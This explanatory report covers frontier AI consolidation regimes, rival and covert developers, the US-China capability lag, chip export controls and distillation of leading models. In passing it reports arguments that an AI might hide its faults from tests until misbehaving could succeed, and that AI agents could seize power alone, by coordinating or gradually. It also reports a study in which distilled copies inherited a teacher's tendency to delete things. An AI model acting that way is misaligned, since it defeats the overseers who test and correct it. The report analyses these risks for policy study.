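# AI developers outside a frontier AI consolidation regime: rival states, covert programs and illicit projects

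## What does consolidation promise, and whom does it leave out?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given date, and the work of building them. A few competing companies, most of them in the United States and China, do nearly all of that work. Some researchers and officials want fewer groups to do it, usually because they fear that someone will build a system that escapes human control. A consolidation regime is a set of rules or mergers that limits frontier development to one project or a few approved ones. The most extreme form is a treaty that halts frontier development everywhere. An outside developer is any developer that the regime does not bind, or that ignores it.

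A regime's options for dealing with outsiders depend on what it takes to build a model. A model consists of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer, used to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that the first known model above 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. If the trend at the time of the estimate continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

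Arithmetic on that scale needs specialized chips. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, and an H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches its speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the same pace, 10^26 would take two centuries, so frontier developers use thousands of chips at once. Few firms can supply them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the factories depend on. China has the beginnings of its own supply chain, but for now whoever controls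 these few firms has power over developers in many countries.

Model weights are much harder to control than chips because they are only data, and whoever has a copy can run and modify the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models' weights were already public, so Scher and colleagues saw no feasible way to stop people from using the models. Their proposal limits only how much further training the models may receive.

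### Why the number of developers matters

In most engineering, builders learn from failed designs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues also work, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this would not work for an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, because its failure would leave nobody to learn from it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues that developers can experiment only on systems too weak to overpower them, and must then apply what they learn to a system that could. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks.) That change of conditions is itself a source of failure, not least because a capable system may work out that misbehaving could now succeed.

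Yudkowsky draws a comparison with space probes. NASA tested the Mars Observer on the ground, knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but still lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA could repair the Viking 1 lander's software by radio until one update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna. A plan to correct an AI after launch could fail in the same way if the fault affects the means of correction.

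Building or deploying a system at that level is a critical attempt, meaning one where a failure of control could not be corrected afterwards. The number of developers matters because each critical attempt is another chance of disaster. A careful group's success shows only that its own system is safe, and a less careful group can still fail a year later. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn* argues that the careful group would therefore need a large lead, and enough secrecy to keep it, to have any hope of stabilizing the situation before others caught up. Scher and colleagues go further and conclude that one superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. They point out that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is considered a success although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. A single exception of that kind would defeat a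 treaty against superintelligence.

Critics mostly dispute the premise that so much depends on one try. In a passage quoted in a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there may be a first critical try but argues that developers can learn a lot beforehand from experiments and trial and error. Another reader of the essay called the dispute quantitative, a matter of how much the lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. That seems right, and neither side has measured it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a reason for pessimism in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast maker 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). He said an AI that understands its situation might hide its faults from tests until hiding them no longer served a purpose.

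Joe Carlsmith makes a different kind of objection in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, where he distinguishes several meanings of the phrase. One AI agent might be able to take over alone, a group of agents might be able to do it only by coordinating, or many agents might each take some power without coordinating, over months or years, until people had none left. In the last case, no single launch is critical, and the number of developers is a poor measure of the danger.

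If Christiano is right, each attempt is less dangerous, but outsiders still pose a risk. Developers learn from experiments only if they run them or read about them, and the lessons help only if they act on the results. A group that is hiding or racing to catch up has less time to do this. The total danger from several attempts depends on whether they would tend to fail for the same reasons.

### The forms of consolidation and whom each binds

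The most concentrated form of consolidation is a single national project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work. The commission's stated aim was to get there first, so any reduction in the number of critical attempts would be a side effect. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, gives security as the motive for such calls, on the ground that private laboratories cannot keep Chinese spies out. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how Washington might shut out other American developers without nationalizing them. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts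 and direct where essential supplies go. If the government used it to claim most of the country's AI chips, other American developers would not have enough for a frontier training run, though it is contested whether the Act reaches that far without Congress or the courts. The project itself would have ample hardware, around 27 million H100-equivalents by the estimate in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* These measures would bind only companies under American law.

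An allied project would add companies from friendly states. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this idea most closely in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end the race among western companies, but Forethought doubts the gain would be large, because regulation could also restrain that race and competition sometimes pushes companies to be safer. China would remain outside, and Forethought's best guess is that it would speed up. The group leans against centralizing, mainly because one project allied to one government would hold so much power, but it considers this conclusion very uncertain.

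A government could also leave frontier work to private companies and require a license for it. Licensing binds every company in the country, including those refused a license, but it affects foreign developers only to the extent that they need that country's chips, cloud services or customers. It still allows more than one company to do frontier work, so its promise lies mostly in the conditions attached to the license. Scher and colleagues reject licensing for this reason, arguing that regulators know no better than companies how to make a superintelligence safe. The United States tried a much weaker measure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP and share their safety test results, but not to ask permission. The order was revoked in January 2025.

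An international agreement is meant to include the rival. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a limit some models had already exceeded by 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any set of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to sit in a declared, monitored facility, and research into more efficient training would be restricted too. Each member state would have to enforce the treaty on every company and person in its territory. States that stay out would not be bound, but members would refuse to sell them AI chips and could escalate to sanctions and eventually to disrupting their projects. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to reach this far because they estimated in 2025 that, if only the two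 leading powers halted, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" also starts with a deal between Washington and Beijing, but it restricts what developers may build, whereas the other forms restrict who may build. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026, and the group's announcement presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Existing companies would keep training models, in data centers that both governments can audit, and each country would regulate its own companies. A shared ceiling on capability would rise in step on both sides, then stop for some years at the level of top human experts, delaying superintelligence until about 2040. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in the 80,000 Hours interview that the plan should let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, because a monopoly on advanced AI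 would be dangerous in itself. More developers are therefore expected at the frontier under Plan A.

If the deal collapses, that choice would leave more groups within reach of a critical attempt. To counter this, Kokotajlo proposes that the parties destroy the data centers built since the deal began, which would remove the added computing power but not the added know-how.

Plan A is a little vague about whom it binds beyond its two founders. It would eventually include every country with a major AI program or a part of the chip supply chain. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the other members as close to observers without a real vote. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that even the founders have no procedure for settling what the rules forbid, only bargaining and the threat to wreck each other's computing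 power. One of the plan's creators replied that muddling through case by case would still be better than having no deal.

### Four kinds of outside developer

Rival states and their companies are the most visible outsiders, and they break no rule by continuing to develop AI. They need not be enemies, and an American project could face a second outside project run by friendly states. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that states other than the United States and China could build competitive frontier models together by pooling their computing power and bringing home their researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in such countries. Keeping up with the frontier as it advances would probably take much more investment than those states have made.

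A covert program is a state's hidden AI development, whether it breaches an agreement or takes place outside one. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but feared they would appear once governments understood what superintelligence could do for them.

Military and intelligence programs can also escape the rules openly if a law or treaty exempts them. A licensing law, for example, might not apply to the armed forces, depending on how the legislature drafts it. The MIRI draft does not exempt them. Its inspectors would still have to establish that a military data center was not training forbidden models, but they could rely more on instruments and less on visits by foreigners.

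An illicit developer is a private group that builds AI in violation of the law where it operates. Unlike a foreign rival, it has to evade the local police. It can start from open weights, and under the MIRI draft it could own up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that someone might gather unmonitored chips into a larger, undeclared cluster, and they ask governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales.

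| Form of consolidation | Rival states and their companies | Covert programs | Exempted military programs | Illicit private developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single national or allied project | Outside | Foreign ones outside | Inside if the project absorbs them | Barred by law or lack of chips; may evade both |
| A few licensed developers | Outside | Foreign ones outside | Outside if the law exempts them | Bound, but may ignore the law |
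| MIRI draft treaty | Members inside; others outside and cut off from chips | Banned, but possible in any member state | No exemption; lighter inspection | Banned; small sets of chips go unmonitored |
| Plan A | US and China inside; others join later | Banned, but a small share of chips may stay hidden | No exemption in principle: all chips go to audited sites | Barred from new chips, which go only to licensed buyers |

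One government, or a few allies, can adopt either of the two domestic forms without China's agreement, but this leaves China, the strongest competitor, unrestricted. A treaty that includes China closes that gap and makes secret programs the main worry, and the treaty's own members may be the likeliest to run them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wrote that the American and Chinese governments could probably give a covert project more computing power and knowledge than any outsider could.

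## How close are Chinese developers to the US frontier?

An American or allied regime would not stop China's developers, so how much time it gains depends on their lag, which is the time they take to match a capability the leader has already shown. Most independent measurements up to September 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American models on public release. Headlines have ranged more widely, from no gap to nine months, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

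### Turning test scores into months

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as science questions or programming jobs. A benchmark can't separate better models from worse ones when they all fail, or all pass, nearly every task, so no single benchmark stays useful for long as models improve. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

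The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method, which borrows from the statistics of school exams. Every model gets one number for its capability, C. Every benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope s that describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

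so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI looks for the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores at once, which means that no model has to take every test. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, sits at 130 by definition, and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 sits at 150.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged the US frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. For each day in that period, it took the best Chinese model available and found the last time the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

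A lag measured in months depends on how fast both the leader and the follower improve. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. The frontier had hardly moved in between. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2 and its successor GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, at 127.6. Progress sped up in September 2024 with the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with six for models without that training. A gap of a few points that amounted to a year or more in early 2024 now amounts to a few months.

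### Chip rules and Chinese releases

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic just as fast but had slower links. Chinese firms could buy these legally until October 2023, when the department began restricting fast chips regardless of link speed. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory, so it was better suited to running models than to training them.

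DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a Chinese hedge fund, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips and released it in December 2024. V3 was almost ten points behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason. R1 narrowed the gap to three points, and American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value after its release.

In April 2025 the US government imposed a license requirement that stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it said it would grant the licenses. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue, while Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent cut. A Commerce Department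 rule of January 2026 made such sales subject to case-by-case review and kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips off limits.

Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic called for tighter controls in July 2026. In September, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) still described China as cut off from Nvidia's best chips and turning to domestic suppliers such as Huawei.

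The table compares some of the main Chinese releases with the leading American model on the day of each release, using Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026.

| Chinese model | Developer | Release | Score | American leader at the time | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1, 142.7 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 |
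| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 146.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 12.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 152.0 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | August 2026 | 156.4 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 6.1 |

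Most of these scores could be off by two or three points, but they don't show the gap closing steadily. It was narrow through much of 2025, widened in the spring of 2026 and narrowed again with Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 were not quite the best Chinese models when they came out, but even the best trailed the US frontier by eight to eleven points that spring.

The chip rules have no clear effect in this record. The two smallest gaps came more than a year after the 2023 rule, and the largest came after the US had loosened its restrictions. This doesn't mean the rules failed, since chips bought before a ban keep working for years and nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited access to chips.

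The table also shows four companies taking turns near the top of the Chinese field. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, saw growing depth in China's AI sector when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models and three American companies seriously competing at the frontier. Few of those dozens are near the frontier, but a regime still probably couldn't slow China much by holding back one or two companies.

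### Did Kimi K3 catch up?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected the reaction. In tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. Moonshot itself published results for 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12.

scaling01 points out what the 35 left out. Two thirds of them tested vision or work as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools. None tested cybersecurity, biology or very long documents, and there was little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI ran itself, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

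K3's overall score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. By that measure, K3 came out four to five months after American models of the same level, a lag at the short end of the usual range.

The gap looked larger in cybersecurity. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested K3 together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one benchmark, models had to build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never built an attack that would let the attacker run any code they liked, which is the worst outcome for a victim. The most capable American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

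The second test simulated an attack on a company network that takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, with no defenders to stop it, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself. The two institutes call these results preliminary.

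### Why the published gaps disagree

The British institute has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the lag for recent models is four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and nearly all the leading American ones are closed, so the open-closed gap is nearly the same as the US-China gap.

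Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed in general capability by an average of four months and eight points between January and late May 2026. These numbers seem to conflict, because at 14 points a year, an eight-point gap should equal about seven months.

The explanation is that Epoch AI's lag estimate allows for uncertainty in the scores, while the eight-point gap is simply the difference between best estimates. To estimate the lag, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This low threshold favors the follower and shortens the lag.

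The estimated lag depends on whether models whose scores are within the margin of error count as equal. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI then scored it at 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025 with 153.5, which puts K2.6 five months behind. But the margins of error on the two scores overlap. If K2.6 counts as a match for Gemini 3 Pro, the lag is measured from the next American model to take the lead, in December, and falls to about four months.

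Epoch AI says the average lag would be six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching. The eight-point gap has a margin of seven to 11 points, or six to nine months at the long-run pace, which roughly agrees with the stricter rule. Six or seven months is the better estimate for anyone planning around a lead, because a 5 percent chance that an open model has caught up is a weak reason to plan as if it has.

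CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026. It used a similar statistical model but chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of the nine were not public. DeepSeek's own figures made V4 look about two months behind, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

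The difference came mostly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On one of CAISI's private tests, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but Epoch AI's independent index puts V4 just below GPT-5.

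The lag can vary by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cybersecurity.

Percentages are the least helpful way to describe the gap. Osmonbekov cites a Stanford report that put Anthropic's top model just 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese rival in early 2026. That number is a ratio of two ratings from Arena, 1,503 and 1,464. Arena shows people two anonymous answers, asks which they prefer and turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning, and here it is 39 points. The leader's expected share of wins is

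1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

so people would prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, that forecast would stay exactly the same but the "lead" would jump to 8.4 percent. Nor do votes on everyday questions reveal much about the hardest work, where a frontier model matters most.

Other percentage estimates of the gap can also mislead. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. When scores are near the top of a test, a gap of a few percent can mean a large difference in the number of errors. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 answered 96 percent of graduate-level science questions correctly and DeepSeek V4 answered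 90 percent, so V4 made two and a half times as many mistakes.

In November 2026 reports began to suggest that the gap might widen instead. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and blamed export controls, immature domestic chip technology and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). A nine-month lag would be long by recent standards but well within the range since 2023.

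American releases that month make a wider gap plausible. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in its 11 November newsletter, and soon placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at about the same level. The independent comparisons with Chinese models described here all predate both. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's September data. The gap is at most that large, because Chinese developers have had months to improve on K3. If none of them had done so by late November, the lag would be nearly nine months by the usual method of looking back to when American models passed K3's level, which was in early March.

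### Models the public has not seen

All these measurements compare public releases, and the leading American companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. The company announced it in April for a limited group of users, and the public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, only in June. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at about 161, higher than any Chinese model had reached by September.

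The size of the lag depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. Looking back, Kimi K3 was four to five months behind. Looking forward, scaling01 projects that Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's level around March 2027 if their trend holds. That would be 11 months after Anthropic announced the model and about a year after its staff first had a version in February 2026, though that version may not have been exactly the one announced. Based only on the faster trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, the date would be around the end of 2026.

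Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs for safety more thoroughly before release, perhaps for an extra month, so comparing released models would understate the American lead. Outsiders have no good way to check this. For a regime worried about critical attempts, the unreleased models are the ones that matter, because a system can escape control inside the company that built it. A secret state program would not appear in any of these rankings.

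### Where the Chinese gains come from

Chinese developers have trained capable models with relatively little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. GPT-4, released in 2023, took five times as much and scored 20 points lower. Grok 4, which xAI released four months before Kimi K2 Thinking, scored only slightly higher than the Kimi model. It may have taken more than a hundred times as much computing power as Kimi, though Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. These figures exclude failed experiments and any work that a developer borrowed from someone else's model.

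Training runs this small can fall below the FLOP thresholds that some rules use. DeepSeek V4 took about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order. Both Chinese models would have exceeded the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft treaty.

Two techniques explain part of the saving. In a "mixture of experts", each piece of text passes through only a few parts of the model. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights but uses 22 billion of them at a time, so each step needs less than a tenth of the arithmetic that using all of them would. The other technique reduces the work done by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word or fragment of text to the others. With basic attention, a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Chinese developers found ways to pick out the most relevant fragments and skip most of the rest. An analyst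 quoted by Osmonbekov says this cut the complexity of the calculation about tenfold.

The savings also reach customers. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. But efficiency can't fully explain how close Chinese developers are to the frontier, because they publish much of what they do, and American companies can adopt the same methods and run them on more chips. Kimi K3 also fits that explanation poorly. It has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model, and scaling01 judges that it reasons less efficiently than its American rivals.

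Chinese developers have relied partly on imported chips, most clearly the H800s used to train DeepSeek V3, and some have also used smuggled chips or data centers abroad. Domestic chips are starting to matter. In June 2026 Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0, which Gul says it trained entirely on Chinese hardware. Within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This shows that Chinese chips can train a useful model, but not necessarily a frontier one, because popularity on OpenRouter depends on price as well as quality.

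The supply of computing power is the harder problem for Chinese developers. A White House report cited by Osmonbekov puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at 74 percent. Even when two models score the same, the side with more chips can run more copies of its model and run them faster.

American officials and companies put more weight on copying. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of large-scale distillation from American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. Followers also benefit without copying, because the leader has already shown which approaches work.

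Which of these explanations is right matters to a consolidation regime because it affects how long the US lead would last if American developers slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer consider this case by dividing Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. If most of the capability is homegrown, Chinese developers would catch up quickly during a pause. Between R1 and Kimi K3, the best Chinese scores rose by about 12 points a year, and at that rate K3's five-point deficit would have closed in roughly five months during a pause. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, they would also slow down once new ones stopped appearing, and the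 same lead would last longer.

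## How far can copying or stealing a leading model carry an excluded developer?

A developer that cannot afford to build a frontier model can still exploit someone else's. One method is distillation, in which the developer queries the model as a customer would and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation is widespread and probably reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, which helps it keep up but doesn't bring it level with the leader. The other method is to steal the model's weights, which gives the developer the model itself and could erase the leader's advantage almost at once.

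### From answers to a trained model

Distillation used to mean only training a small network to reproduce the probability that a larger one gave to every possible answer, as researchers at Google did in 2015. Companies that sell access to language models don't reveal those probabilities, so a customer can collect only text. In the modern practice, one model, the teacher, writes examples, and another, the student, learns from them. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for this.

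The developer first gathers prompts in areas where its model is weak, such as programming, and sends them to the teacher. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts a typical collection at around a million prompts and says that good prompts are often harder to get than good answers. The most useful answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. American companies usually hide this reasoning or show only a summary, but in experiments for *The Distillation Game* (2026), students trained on summaries from commercial models still gained some of the teacher's ability.

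Next the developer filters the answers to remove duplicates and errors. Where a computer can check the answers, such as by running tests on code, the developer can keep only those that work. It then trains the student to predict the teacher's answers piece by piece, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The student picks up the teacher's phrasing along with its methods, which is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude.

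The last stage is reinforcement learning. The student model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The teacher model's answers are of little use here because the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power in this stage, so a developer copying a model still needs many chips.

Fine-tuning makes reinforcement learning easier to start, since a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. But *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning to start from. This method was less efficient and produced slightly odd results.

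A teacher model can also grade the student's attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that grading matters most for work that is hard to check, such as converting a large program to another language. Lambert doubts it adds much, and says Chinese developers couldn't afford to use the strongest models this way.

### What a student learns well and badly

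Some of the best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the outputs of its own R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Weights in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
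|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student model looks like a decent copy if judged on MATH alone, but its score on the science questions is only a little above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A copier can therefore match a leader on a few chosen tests while remaining well behind it in general.

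Distillation transfers factual recall especially badly. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compared several versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical concepts and other factual questions. The distilled version consistently did worse than one trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and sometimes worse than the original model. In some transcripts, the distilled version wrote "Wait..." as if reconsidering, then kept its first guess.

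Programming skill transfers better. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) took a model already trained in software repair and fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded work sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The resulting model performed about as well as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 49 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62.3 percent.

A small model can go further with more data. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes a 32-billion-weight model that learned from about 313,000 sessions by Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model, and solved 62.2 percent of test tasks. That matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score about 14 months after that model's release, and the smaller model's makers didn't need access to an American company's model.

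A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) showed experimentally that as a teacher improved, a student of fixed size eventually got worse because it could no longer imitate the teacher. Lambert reports that builders of open models have also struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better as a teacher.

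Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving there. Epoch AI weakly concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. By comparison, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai, two of its Chinese competitors, combined.

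Copies also pose safety problems. Anthropic warns that they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. The original's faults may still carry over. In one experiment in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models were distilled from a teacher model of the same size that tended to delete things. The students chose deletion 35.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 1.2 percent without that training. Averages for individual training runs ranged from 9 to 60 percent. If copies inherit hidden faults from a leading model, several developers' critical attempts could fail for the same reason.

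### The accusations of 2026

When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI raised the subject again on 12 February 2026 in a memo to a House committee on China. *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, published by The News, quotes OpenAI's complaint of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on its work and that of other American developers.

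Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers and other intermediaries. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

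In a memorandum on 23 April, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios also accused groups, most of them based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that he doubted models built this way would be reliable. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would publicly list the companies responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

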